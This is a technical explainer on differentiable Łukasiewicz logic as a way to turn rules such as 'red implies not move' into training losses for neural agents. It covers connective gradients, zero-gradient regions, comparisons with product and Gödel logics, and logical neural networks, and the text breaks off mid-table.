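# Differentiable Łukasiewicz logic for encoding norms and constraints in learned agents

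## How a rule becomes a training loss

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be false (0), true (1), or true to some degree in between. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed it around 1920. Its connectives ("not", "and", "or", "implies") are short sums cut off at 0 and 1, so a small change in the value of one part usually makes a small change in the value of the whole formula. This lets engineers train a neural network on a written rule alongside the task it has to learn. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) call the wider family of such methods differentiable fuzzy logics. The most important rules here are those for agents, which are systems that choose actions, such as a car that should not drive on red.

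### Policies, losses and gradients

A policy is the part of an agent that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. In a learned agent it is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a camera image of a junction, a car's policy might return 0.6 for "move" and 0.4 for "stay".

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and training lowers it. If the car should imitate a careful driver, the loss might be the gap between the network's output and what the driver did. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes these slopes and moves each parameter a small step against its slope, so a parameter whose slope is zero doesn't move.

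Rules that are either kept or broken are awkward to train on with gradient descent. In the rule "if the light is red, do not move", for example, "move" might count as true whenever the policy's output is above 0.5. At a red light, outputs of 0.6, 0.59 and 0.51 then all break the rule. A loss that equals 1 for a broken rule and 0 for a kept one is flat on both sides of 0.5, with a jump between them. Its gradient at 0.6 is zero, so gradient descent does not lower the output, even though 0.59 would be a step in the right direction.

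Ordinary logic can be written as arithmetic. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a, "and" becomes the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger. The same arithmetic works if a statement's truth degree is any number from 0 to 1. A predicate is a statement about a situation, and a network, sensor or simulator computes its truth degree. Łukasiewicz logic keeps the same "not" and uses sums clipped to the range from 0 to 1 for the other connectives.

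### The red-light example

Suppose that the car's light detector gives the predicate "red" a truth degree of 0.9, and that the policy gives "move" 0.6. The rule is "red implies not move". Two Łukasiewicz connectives are enough to evaluate it:

- not a = 1 − a
- a implies b = min(1, 1 − a + b)

"Not move" has truth degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the rule has truth degree min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.5. The violation loss for a rule that the designer asserts is 1 minus the rule's truth degree, so here it is also 0.5.

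For any truth degrees of "red" and "move", the same violation loss is max(0, red + move − 1). When the two degrees add up to more than 1, the loss is positive, and lowering "move" by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.01. The slope at 0.6 is therefore no longer zero. The training software multiplies this slope by the rate at which "move" changes with each parameter to get the loss's slope for every parameter at once. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, a tutorial that also uses a car at a red light, Sulc (2026) says the implication works as a loss because of this linear drop. Clipping does leave flat stretches elsewhere, which matter once formulas get longer.

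A car trained on this rule alone could satisfy it by never moving. Designers therefore add the violation loss to the loss for the task:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation loss

The penalty weight λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the task. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) train image classifiers with a sum of this form. In *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, Upreti and Belle (2026) describe the same construction for networks that generate synthetic data.

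A simple example shows the effect of the weight. The car's only task is to cross the junction, its task loss is 1 − move, and "red" stays at 0.9.

| "move" | Task loss | Violation loss | Total loss, λ = 0.5 | Total loss, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

When the rule's weight λ is 2, the total loss is lowest at "move" = 0.1, where the rule holds completely. When λ is 0.5, the total loss is lowest at "move" = 1, so a training run that reaches the minimum produces a car that drives through the light. The minimum switches between these two values at λ = 1. In a real system nobody knows this threshold in advance, because the task loss is not linear and the rule applies only in some situations.

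### From many-valued logic to neural networks

Łukasiewicz came to many-valued logic through the problem of free will. He argued that if a prediction about tomorrow is already true today, the event has to happen, so an agent can be free only if the prediction is not yet true. He gave such statements a third value, "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* entry dates the idea to 1917. Łukasiewicz announced it in a farewell lecture at the University of Warsaw in March 1918 and presented it to a wider academic public in two talks in Lwów in June 1920. In 1922 he extended the scheme to any number of values between 0 and 1, with the same formula for implication as in the red-light example. He and Alfred Tarski published the infinite-valued system in 1930. Fuzzy logic grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on sets with degrees of membership, and Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph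 made it a branch of mathematical logic. Among the fuzzy logics that generalise "and" in the standard way, Łukasiewicz's is the only one whose connectives are all continuous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry. This means that no connective's value jumps suddenly during training.

The mathematical connection between Łukasiewicz logic and neural networks predates its use in training. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic compute exactly the continuous functions from truth degrees to truth degrees that are made of linear pieces with integer coefficients. In *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, Leuştean and Macovei (2025) recount that if the logic also allows fractional coefficients, its formulas match the functions computed by a standard layered network whose units clip their outputs to the range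 from 0 to 1.

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) brought truth degrees into the training of modern networks. A network computes each predicate, and training searches for parameters that make a whole set of formulas as true as possible. Łukasiewicz logic is one of several options for the connectives. The paper's demonstration used facts about fourteen people, some of them smokers, and general rules such as "the friends of smokers smoke". The facts contradicted some of the rules, so the system could not make every formula fully true. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) instead gave every connective and proposition in a formula its own neuron, which carries a lower and an upper bound on the truth degree. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) extended that design to obligation, knowledge, belief and time. *Continuous Modal Logical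 Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2026) then replaced the finite list of situations with a continuous space and learned random dynamics. This modal work is very recent and has thin evidence behind it. Sulc calls the tutorial's case studies illustrations, not benchmarks, and reports that an established, simpler method does as well or better on most of the tasks.

### Facts, output constraints and norms

"Red implies not move" has the same logical form as "red implies not green", but violations of the two rules need different repairs. If the detector gives "red" 0.9 and "green" 0.3 for the same lamp, the second rule has a violation loss of 0.2, calculated as before.

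A rule can state a fact about the world, such as that a traffic light is not red and green at once. When the network's outputs contradict this rule, at least one output is wrong, and lowering either the red or the green score may be the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this use of rules with a picture of a chair. The network gives a score of 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it, but it gives the second object only 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". The rule is that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. With the Łukasiewicz connectives, its truth value is 0.75, which leaves a loss of 0.25. Reducing that loss can raise the cushion and armrest scores even though nobody has labelled the picture.

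A car that drives on red breaks the norm "do not drive on red", but the norm still applies and the observation that the car moved is correct. The designer wants training to fix the violation only by making the car move less. The formula doesn't encode this preference, because lowering the truth degree of "red" by 0.1 raises the formula's truth degree as much as lowering that of "move" by 0.1. If training can also adjust the detector, the detector may learn to detect fewer red lights.

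A constraint on outputs limits what the system may emit and can be checked from the output alone. For example, in the synthetic taxi records of Upreti and Belle, every drop-off has to come after its pick-up. Facts about the world often turn into constraints of this kind. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 requirements for a system that labels road users, their actions and their locations in 22 driving videos. They kept a requirement only if all the human-made labels satisfied it. They kept "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time" but left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians sometimes do not, and remarked that rules of this sort might need modal operators.

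Leaving out the norm made sense for a perception system. A detector trained to treat that norm as a fact might learn to mislabel a pedestrian who steps into the road where the norm forbids it, and that is the pedestrian it is most important to detect. For an agent's own actions, however, the designer wants to teach the norm, so the formalism has to distinguish what happens from what is permitted. Modal versions do this with a separate operator for obligation.

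### Soft and hard constraints

Any of these rules can be imposed as a soft or a hard constraint. Upreti and Belle call a constraint soft if the network can trade it against the rest of its loss, and hard if no output can break it. The red-light rule with a penalty weight is soft, as the column for λ = 0.5 shows. To make it hard, a designer can add a step after the policy that caps "move" at 1 − red. When "red" is 0.9, the cap lowers a "move" value of 0.6 to 0.1, and the rule has truth degree 1 whatever the policy's parameters are. For the taxi records, a generator can compute the drop-off time as the pick-up time plus a positive number, so no trip ends before it starts.

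A hard constraint guarantees that the formula holds, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs. If the detector returns 0.2 for "red" when the light is red, the cap lets "move" go up to 0.8. Hard constraints can also distort the outputs. Upreti and Belle studied a layer that shifts each invalid record to the nearest valid one. Where the permitted gap between two quantities was tiny compared with the quantities, nearly all records ended up at the edge of what the rule allowed. Every record was valid, but the gaps no longer resembled those in real data.

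Researchers broadly agree that a penalty alone does not guarantee that a network will follow the rule. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) treats this as obvious for all methods that put the rule in the loss, and says their benefit is learning from less data or from unlabelled data. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) adds that the designer must choose a weight for the penalty. How far a network falls short depends on the task. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), networks trained with a penalty reached a consistency of 0.23 to 0.42 on sudoku and about 0.21 on a visual reasoning task, where 1 is full consistency. That penalty came from a probabilistic reading of the formula, so the figures do not measure Łukasiewicz losses. A method that builds the formula into the prediction step satisfies it by construction.

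Training on data without any rules can do even worse. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video networks that had learned from labels only, and more than 90 percent of their predictions broke at least one of the 243 requirements. When the team added a rule-based loss and an output correction step to one of these networks, its predictions broke none, and its detection score rose slightly, from 30.78 to 31.81. The correction step accounts for the full compliance, since the loss alone does not guarantee it.

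Any mistake in the formula also affects both approaches. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, a language model wrote one formula so strictly that it accepted only 2 percent of the correct answers, and training with that formula as a penalty lowered consistency by 0.23.

Flinkow and colleagues point out that a violation loss changes the parameters during training but is absent when the agent acts, and that such training does not formally guarantee a property in all possible cases. Even a loss of exactly zero does not ensure that the agent always obeys the rule. The car trained with a weight of 2 ends at "move" = 0.1, which satisfies the rule completely, but if it treats that 0.1 as a probability and draws its action at random, it will still drive through one red light in ten. The zero loss also applies only to one formula, one detector's output for "red", and the situations that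 training contained.

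## The Łukasiewicz connectives and their gradients

The red-light rule needed only "not" and "implies", but most rules for an agent need more. For example, "If the light is red and no officer is waving traffic on, stop or reverse" also needs "and" and "or". All four Łukasiewicz connectives can be defined using the same measure of how far a statement falls short of true. This measure also determines when gradient descent changes the truth degree of part of a rule, and which part.

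### Deriving the connectives

A statement with truth degree a falls short of full truth by 1 − a, which is also the truth degree of "not a". Łukasiewicz's "and" adds up the shortfalls of its parts. If "red" has 0.9 and "no officer" has 0.8, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, and the conjunction has truth degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In general the result is 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1, cut off at 0:

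a and b = max(0, a + b − 1)

"Or" follows from De Morgan's law, which equates "a or b" with "it is not the case that both a and b are false":

a or b = 1 − max(0, (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 1) = min(1, a + b)

There are two standard ways to define "implies", and they agree in Łukasiewicz logic. The first defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", which gives min(1, 1 − a + b). The second defines it as the largest x for which "a and x" is no truer than b. This value, called the residuum, ensures that a conclusion is at least as true as the condition and the rule taken together. Since a + x − 1 ≤ b exactly when x ≤ 1 − a + b, the residuum is also min(1, 1 − a + b).

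The violation loss of an implication is 1 − min(1, 1 − a + b) = max(0, a − b). This equals the truth degree of "a and not b", which is max(0, a + (1 − b) − 1), so the loss is the degree to which the condition holds while the conclusion fails. For the red-light rule, the loss is the truth degree of "red and move", or max(0, red + move − 1).

### The product and Gödel alternatives

A t-norm is any function for "and" that ignores the order and grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and returns a when its inputs are a and 1. Besides Łukasiewicz's, the usual choices are multiplication and the minimum, which is called the Gödel t-norm. Van Krieken and colleagues derived the gradients of these and several others. The table lists the main ones, with 1 − a as "not a" throughout. Traditional product and Gödel logic define "not a" as 1 if a is 0 and as 0 otherwise. This function has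 no usable slope, so researchers who train with these logics usually replace it.

| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) | ab | min(a, b) |
| Slope in a | 1 if a + b > 1, else 0 | b | 1 if a < b, else 0 |
| a or b | min(1, a + b) | a + b − ab | max(a, b) |
| Slope in a | 1 if a + b < 1, else 0 | 1 − b | 1 if a > b, else 0 |
| a implies b, as "not a, or b" | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 − a + ab | max(1 − a, b) |
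| Slopes in a and in b | −1 and 1 if a > b, else 0 | b − 1 and a | −1 and 0 if 1 − a > b, else 0 and 1 |
| a implies b, as residuum | min(1, 1 − a + b) | b/a if a > b, else 1 | b if a > b, else 1 |
| Slopes in a and in b | −1 and 1 if a > b, else 0 | −b/a² and 1/a if a > b, else 0 | 0 and 1 if a > b, else 0 |

Every slope in the Łukasiewicz column is 0, 1 or −1. The training software multiplies the slopes of all the layers in a nested formula, so a Łukasiewicz gradient either keeps its full size or becomes zero. The slopes in product logic are mostly fractions, so multiplying them gives smaller gradients as formulas grow.

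### Which part of the rule the gradient changes

In the red-light example, "red" is 0.9 and "move" is 0.6, so the conclusion "not move" has truth degree 0.4. The choice of connectives changes the loss only slightly here but changes the gradient greatly.

| Implication | Violation loss | Slope in "move" | Slope in "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, "not a, or b" | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
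| Product, residuum | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Gödel, either form | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

The two Łukasiewicz slopes are equal, so if training could change "move" and "red" directly, in small steps, both would fall at the same rate until the loss reached zero at "red" = 0.65 and "move" = 0.35. Half of the improvement would come from lowering the car's "move" value and half from lowering the detector's "red" value, even though the light really is red. In a real network, training changes parameters, so the split also depends on how strongly each output responds to them.

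The first product version of the violation loss is red × move. Its slope in "move" is the value of "red", 0.9, and its slope in "red" is the value of "move", 0.6, so the behaviour gets the larger push. Under these slopes red² − move² stays constant, so "move" reaches 0 when "red" has fallen to about 0.67. The car now stops completely, but the detector has lost almost as much confidence as before. If the detector instead gives "red" only 0.6 and the policy gives "move" 0.9, the larger push falls on "red". An uncertain detector combined with a policy that strongly favours moving is dangerous, and in that case the product loss mainly trains the detector to lower its value for "red".

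Van Krieken and colleagues call this the imbalance between the condition and the conclusion of an implication. Their example is "all ravens are black". If a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black, training can raise the score for "black", lower the score for "raven", do some of both, or accept the object as an exception. The Łukasiewicz implication corrects both scores equally, which they call the "distrust" option. They argue that lowering "raven" is usually right, since most things that are not black are not ravens.

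The opposite argument applies to a norm. How often lights are red has no bearing on whether the car should stop at a red light, and the designer always wants the correction to fall on "move". The Gödel residuum does this because its slope in the condition is always zero. But whenever the condition is truer than the conclusion, its loss doesn't depend on how true the condition is. At a light with "red" = 0.1 and "move" = 0.95, the Łukasiewicz loss is 0.05 and the Gödel residuum's loss is 0.95, so a car trained with the Gödel residuum would learn to stop at green lights.

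A simpler remedy is to keep the Łukasiewicz formula and block the gradient into the detector, so that training treats "red" as a fixed number. This works if the detector and the policy are separate networks. If they share layers, a change that lowers "move" can still alter "red".

### The zero-gradient region

The Łukasiewicz implication is flat wherever the condition is no truer than the conclusion. The rule then counts as fully true, so it makes sense for it to contribute no gradient. But the same thing happens when the detector can't tell the colour of the light and the policy is undecided, so that "red" and "move" are both 0.5. The loss is max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, which gives training nothing to correct. The product loss at the same point is 0.25, with a slope of 0.5 in each input.

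The flat part of "and" causes more trouble, because it covers the cases where the statement is furthest from true. If a and b are both 0.4, the conjunction is 0 and stays 0 when either of them rises a little. A conjunction of n statements has truth degree max(0, sum of truth degrees − (n − 1)), so its gradient is nonzero only if the average truth degree exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten statements and 0.99 for a hundred. Ten rules that each hold to degree 0.85 therefore form a conjunction with truth degree 0 and zero gradient.

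Van Krieken and colleagues calculated the fraction of the input space where the gradient is nonzero. For two inputs, the region with a gradient is the triangle above the line a + b = 1, which is half of the unit square. For three, it is a pyramid in one corner of the cube, with volume 1/6. If the last of n inputs falls short of 1 by t, the other shortfalls must add up to less than 1 − t, which multiplies the volume of their region by (1 − t)^(n − 1). Averaging this factor over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/n, so adding the nth input divides the volume by n. The volume for n inputs is therefore 1/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

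| Statements joined by "and" | Share of the unit cube with a gradient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/24 |
| 10 | 1/3,628,800 |

These shares assume that every combination of truth degrees is equally likely. A trained network's outputs are not uniform, and a network that already follows its rules may stay in the favourable corner. The figures better describe the start of training, when it matters most that the rules have an effect. "Or" also has a nonzero gradient in only 1/n! of the space, but where its gradient is zero, the statement already counts as true.

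Long conjunctions are common because rules containing "always" or "for every" expand into conjunctions. For a drive of a hundred time steps, "At every moment, if the light is red, do not move" joins a hundred implications. The usual remedy is to drop the cut-off and add or average the violation losses across moments. This gives every violated moment a gradient, but the result is no longer the truth degree of the whole rule. If a car obeys at 99 moments and fully violates the rule at one, the average truth degree is 0.99, but the Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0.

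Multiplying truth degrees causes a milder version of the same problem. The product of a hundred truth degrees of 0.9 is about 0.00003, and its slope with respect to each one is about as small. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the slope with respect to each truth degree becomes 1 divided by that degree. This doesn't work for the Łukasiewicz conjunction in its flat region, where the value is exactly 0 and has no logarithm.

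Gradient descent can get stuck even on short formulas. Van Krieken and colleagues ran it on "(a and b) or (c and not a)" from random starting values. It reached a truth value of 1 from every start with the Gödel connectives, but from only about 83.5 percent of starts with the Łukasiewicz connectives. At a = 0.3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, for example, both Łukasiewicz conjunctions are 0 and have zero gradient, so gradient descent doesn't change the values.

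### Which classical laws survive

Łukasiewicz logic keeps many of the laws of classical logic. The law of excluded middle holds at every truth degree a, since "a or not a" is min(1, a + (1 − a)) = 1. Double negation holds because 1 − (1 − a) = a. De Morgan's laws and the law of non-contradiction also hold.

With the Łukasiewicz connectives, the empty rule "the light is red or it is not red" has zero loss and zero gradient, so adding it doesn't affect training. With the product connectives, the same rule has truth degree 1 − a + a² for detector output a, which is 0.75 at a = 0.5. Training would then push the detector towards 0 or 1, even though the rule contains no information about the light.

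Contraposition also holds. "Red implies not move" and "move implies not red" are the same function, so the gradient has the same magnitude for "red" as for "move". A designer who wants to correct only the behaviour has to give up contraposition or intervene outside the formula.

The best-known law that fails in Łukasiewicz logic is idempotence, the principle that "a and a" equals a. Here "a and a" is max(0, 2a − 1), so 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.5 becomes 0. Stating a rule with truth degree 0.9 twice therefore raises its violation loss from 0.1 to 0.2, as if the designer had doubled the penalty weight. Below 0.5, the repeated rule has no gradient. If a long rule book states the same prohibition in two chapters, the duplicate unintentionally changes the training process.

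Łukasiewicz logic also has an idempotent "and". The formula "a and (a implies b)" equals min(a, b), the Gödel conjunction, which logicians call the weak conjunction. A designer can use it for rules that may repeat, but the whole gradient then goes to whichever part is least true.

*Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) measures how well relaxations preserve the laws of classical logic. It takes statements that are always true in classical logic and averages each one's truth degree over all values of its parts, so a fully preserved law scores 1.

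| Law | Łukasiewicz | Product, "not a, or b" | Product, residuum | Gödel, "not a, or b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or not a | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| a is equivalent to not not a | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a is equivalent to (a and a) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Łukasiewicz logic preserved truths best across the full list of laws. The study tested the hypothesis that a logic that preserves more truths trains better.

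### Experiments on the choice of connectives

Van Krieken and colleagues ran their comparison in 2020 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels for 1 percent of the training images and used rules to learn from the rest. One part of the network predicted which digit an image shows, and a second part predicted whether two images show the same digit. One set of rules linked the two predictions, with statements such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, x and y are the same digit". Another set described pairs of digits that add up to nine. Without any rules, the network recognised 95.2 percent of the test digits.

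They first took all connectives from one logic, then started from a mixture that had worked well in early trials and replaced one kind of connective at a time. The table gives the percentage of test digits recognised.

| Connectives replaced | Rules | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Same digit | 94.9 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| All | Sum to nine | 95.2 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| "For every" only | Same digit | 78.2 | 96.3 | 86.6 |
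| "And" and "or" only | Sum to nine | 97.0 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| "Implies" only, as "not a, or b" | Same digit | 96.0 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

The first two rows make the product logic look somewhat better than it is, because its rules had ten times the penalty weight of the others. The Łukasiewicz result in the second row equals the baseline because the rules' gradient was zero throughout the run.

The bottom three rows are more informative. The Łukasiewicz conjunction badly hurt performance when used as a "for every". A batch of 64 images has 4,096 ordered pairs, and the conjunction has a gradient only while their shortfalls add up to less than 1. When it does, every pair gets the full slope at once, so the total gradient is very large. The same formulas were among the best when used as an ordinary "and" and "or" inside a rule, with few inputs. The product's "for every" in this table uses the logarithm,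 and van Krieken and colleagues credit much of the product logic's success to it.

They also measured how the gradient was divided between condition and conclusion. The Łukasiewicz implication put half of its gradient on conclusions, and only 7 percent of that half raised a conclusion that was true according to the labels. The product implication put 9 percent of its gradient on conclusions, and 73 percent of that was correct. On conditions, both were right more than 90 percent of the time, but this is easy to achieve because a condition such as "both images are zeros" is false for about 99 percent of random pairs, so lowering it is nearly always correct. The Gödel residuum, which never changes the condition, performed worst of all the implications, at 90.5 percent. For a perception task, this is good evidence that training has to be free to revise the condition. A driving norm requires training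 to leave the condition alone, so the ranking of implications doesn't carry over to agents.

Mixing connectives from different families and training on both sets of rules gave the best result, 98.0 percent. The mixture no longer satisfies the usual logical laws. The ladder network, which uses no rules, had already reached 98.9 percent with only 100 labelled images.

Medina Grespan and colleagues also used MNIST. They trained one network to name digits from labelled images, and two more to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of two images. They gave these two only rules, such as "if the first image is a 3 and the second a 4, the sum is 7", and no labels. With 1,000 labelled digits, the two arithmetic networks averaged 88.0 percent accuracy under the product residuum, 87.3 under Gödel and 75.9 under Łukasiewicz. With 25,000 labelled digits, the figures were 91.8, 91.5 and 82.3.

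In a second task, the networks divided sentences into phrases, with rules about which word labels may follow each other. With a tenth of the training data, the product residuum scored 80.1 out of 100, Łukasiewicz 76.8 and Gödel 70.8. Most of that gap came from using the connectives to combine the labelled examples. The rules added only 0.7 points to the product score and 0.3 to the Łukasiewicz.

Łukasiewicz logic preserved the most classical laws but trained badly because of its zero-gradient region. Medina Grespan and colleagues wrote the whole training set as one long conjunction, and a network with random initial parameters never gets near the small region where that conjunction has a nonzero gradient. They therefore replaced the conjunction with a sum of truth degrees. Their Łukasiewicz scores come from this loosened version, and the network would have learned nothing with the strict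 one. For the Gödel scores, they had to train with the product connectives first.

In one comparison, they left the logic out of the arithmetic step. They trained the digit network first, used it to label the image pairs, and then trained the other two networks on those labels. This did slightly better than training everything together, with 93.0 percent for the product connectives and 25,000 labels. This approach was possible only because these rules determine the answer once the digits are known.

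Both studies are several years old and used small networks on recognition tasks, and neither tested an agent, so their rankings are weak evidence about learned policies. Their explanation of the Łukasiewicz failures is stronger because it follows from the formula and applies to networks of any size.

### Desirable properties that conflict

Researchers later examined whether a better set of connectives could avoid these trade-offs. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni et al., 2024) analyses six logics using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The six are the three logics above, a family that interpolates between Łukasiewicz and Gödel, and two logics designed for training, DL2 and STL. DL2 adds up the sizes of violations without an upper limit. STL, named after signal temporal logic, combines statements by a smooth weighted average.

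A conjunction has the shadow-lifting property if, when several statements have the same truth degree, raising any one of them raises the conjunction. The property reflects the idea that partial progress on a set of rules should count. The Łukasiewicz "and" lacks it because the conjunction stays at zero throughout its flat region, and the minimum lacks it because raising one of two equal numbers leaves their minimum unchanged.

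| Logic | "a and a" equals a | Grouping doesn't matter | Shadow-lifting | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | yes, without "not" |
| STL | yes | no | yes | yes, without "not" |

No row has "yes" in all of the first three columns. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed the STL version, proved that no conjunction can have all three properties. There is a short proof for conjunctions that are smooth where their inputs are equal. Let p be a fixed truth degree. If grouping and repetition don't matter, "p and (p and q)" equals "p and q", so applying "p and" a second time changes nothing. At q = p, this operation returns p, so by the chain rule its slope s there satisfies s × s = s, and s is 0 or 1. Shadow-lifting rules out 0, so the slope is 1, and the same holds for the other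 input. Raising both inputs by 0.01 should therefore raise the conjunction by about 0.02. But "p and p" equals p, so it rises by only 0.01.

Soundness, in the last column, means that a formula with the value "true" is also true in ordinary logic. Łukasiewicz logic is unsound once rules compare numbers, because Affeldt and colleagues give a false comparison a partial degree of truth. For "speed is at most the limit", a violation gets 1 minus the difference of the two numbers divided by their sum. A car doing 60 where the limit is 20 gets 1 − 40/80 = 0.5. If a rule offers two alternatives and the car fails each by this margin, the Łukasiewicz "or" adds 0.5 and 0.5 and returns 1, so the violation loss is zero although the car has met neither alternative. The problem disappears if the parts of a formula can only be exactly 0 or 1, because the connectives then agree with ordinary logic.

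The team also found mistakes by using the proof assistant. They had earlier argued on paper that the interpolating family, named after Ronald Yager, is sound, but it cannot be, because it includes Łukasiewicz logic. The published proof of shadow-lifting for STL had covered only one of two cases, and they supplied the other.

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to the algebra and proof theory of the same logics, using Coq's successor Rocq. Łukasiewicz logic does well on both. Its "implies" is the residuum of its "and", its double negation cancels, and it has a sound system of formal proof rules. It still lacks idempotence and shadow-lifting, and no logic in the study has every property on the list. The paper names the product logic and DL2 as the promising candidates for designers who want the algebra,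 the proof rules and shadow-lifting together.

Some of the logics have a parameter that adjusts the trade-off between these properties. As STL's parameter grows, its conjunction approaches the minimum. In the limit, the grouping of conjuncts no longer matters, but shadow-lifting is lost. Affeldt and colleagues suggest making more use of such logics, though choosing the parameter still means trading one property against the other.

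### Formulas as ReLU networks

Łukasiewicz formulas are made of straight pieces, and so are the functions that many neural networks compute. The most common unit in such networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) for a weighted sum x of its inputs. Each Łukasiewicz connective needs at most one:

- a and b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a or b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- a implies b = 1 − ReLU(a − b)

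The violation loss of the red-light rule, max(0, red + move − 1), is a single ReLU with weights 1 and 1 and an offset of −1. Its zero-gradient region is the flat half of the ReLU. The product connectives are curved, so no finite ReLU network reproduces them exactly.

Some ReLU networks can also be translated into Łukasiewicz formulas. In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) used McNaughton's theorem (1951) to prove that ReLU networks with integer weights, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, compute exactly the functions that Łukasiewicz formulas express. Their procedure for extracting the formula first replaces each ReLU with units that clip their output to the range from 0 to 1. It then translates each unit separately by reducing its weights one step at a time, and finally substitutes the resulting formulas into one another,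 layer by layer.

In one example, the procedure translates a clipped unit that computes x − y + z − 1 into "x and z and not y". This is correct because subtracting the three shortfalls, 1 − x, 1 − z and y, from 1 gives x − y + z − 1. *Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks* (2024) applies the same method to a difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(x + y + z) − ReLU(x + y + z − 1), and recovers "x or y or z".

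Networks trained in the ordinary way don't have whole-number weights. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) describes the extensions of the logic that cover them, from fractions to multiplication by real numbers. The formulas may also be far too long to read. Zhang and Bölcskei's bound on formula length for a single unit doubles each time the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights grows by 1. With a sum of 20, the inputs may appear in the formula about a million times.

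Two formulas that compute the same function have the same loss and the same gradients at every input. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses C. C. Chang's theorem that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic are enough to turn any formula into any other that computes the same function. A designer can therefore use these axioms to simplify a rule without affecting training, for instance by replacing an implication with its contrapositive. Deleting a repeated condition is not a permitted step, and it changes what the network learns.

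## Logical neural networks

The violation loss for the red-light rule is calculated in one direction, from the truth degrees of "red" and "move" to the truth degree of the rule. A logical neural network also calculates in reverse, so if the rule holds and the light is red, it calculates how true "move" can be. Riegel and colleagues at IBM Research designed it in 2020 as a single system for learning and logical deduction, in which the network and the set of formulas are the same object. Riegel (2021), in *Neural=Symbolic*, contrasts this design with neural networks that logic merely informs and with logic extracted from a network afterwards.

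### One neuron for each part of a formula

The network for "red implies not move" has four neurons: "red", "move", "not" and "implies". The "not" neuron takes its input from "move", and the "implies" neuron takes its inputs from "red" and "not". Each occurrence of a connective gets its own neuron, but all occurrences of a proposition share one. If the designer adds the rule "if an ambulance is behind, move", the network gets a second "implies" neuron, which connects to the existing "move" neuron. Each rule can then affect what the network infers from the other.

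For rules about many objects or moments, each neuron has a table with one row per object or moment. "For every" takes the lowest value in the table, and "there is" takes the highest. Taking the lowest value avoids the zero-gradient region of long Łukasiewicz conjunctions, but only the row with that value then receives a gradient.

### Weights and bias

Each connective has a weight w for every input x, and a bias β:

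- "and": f(β − Σ w(1 − x))
- "or": f(1 − β + Σ wx)
- "x implies y": f(1 − β + w₁(1 − x) + w₂y)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all inputs, and the function f keeps the result between 0 and 1. If f clips values to this range and every weight and the bias equal 1, these are the ordinary Łukasiewicz connectives. Riegel and colleagues also allow a smooth S-shaped curve for f and give weighted versions of the Gödel connectives.

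The "and" neuron multiplies each input's shortfall from 1 by that input's weight, then subtracts the results from β. The table shows the output when "red" is 0.9 and "no officer" is 0.8.

| Weight of "red" | Weight of "no officer" | Bias | "Red and no officer" |
|---|---|---|---|
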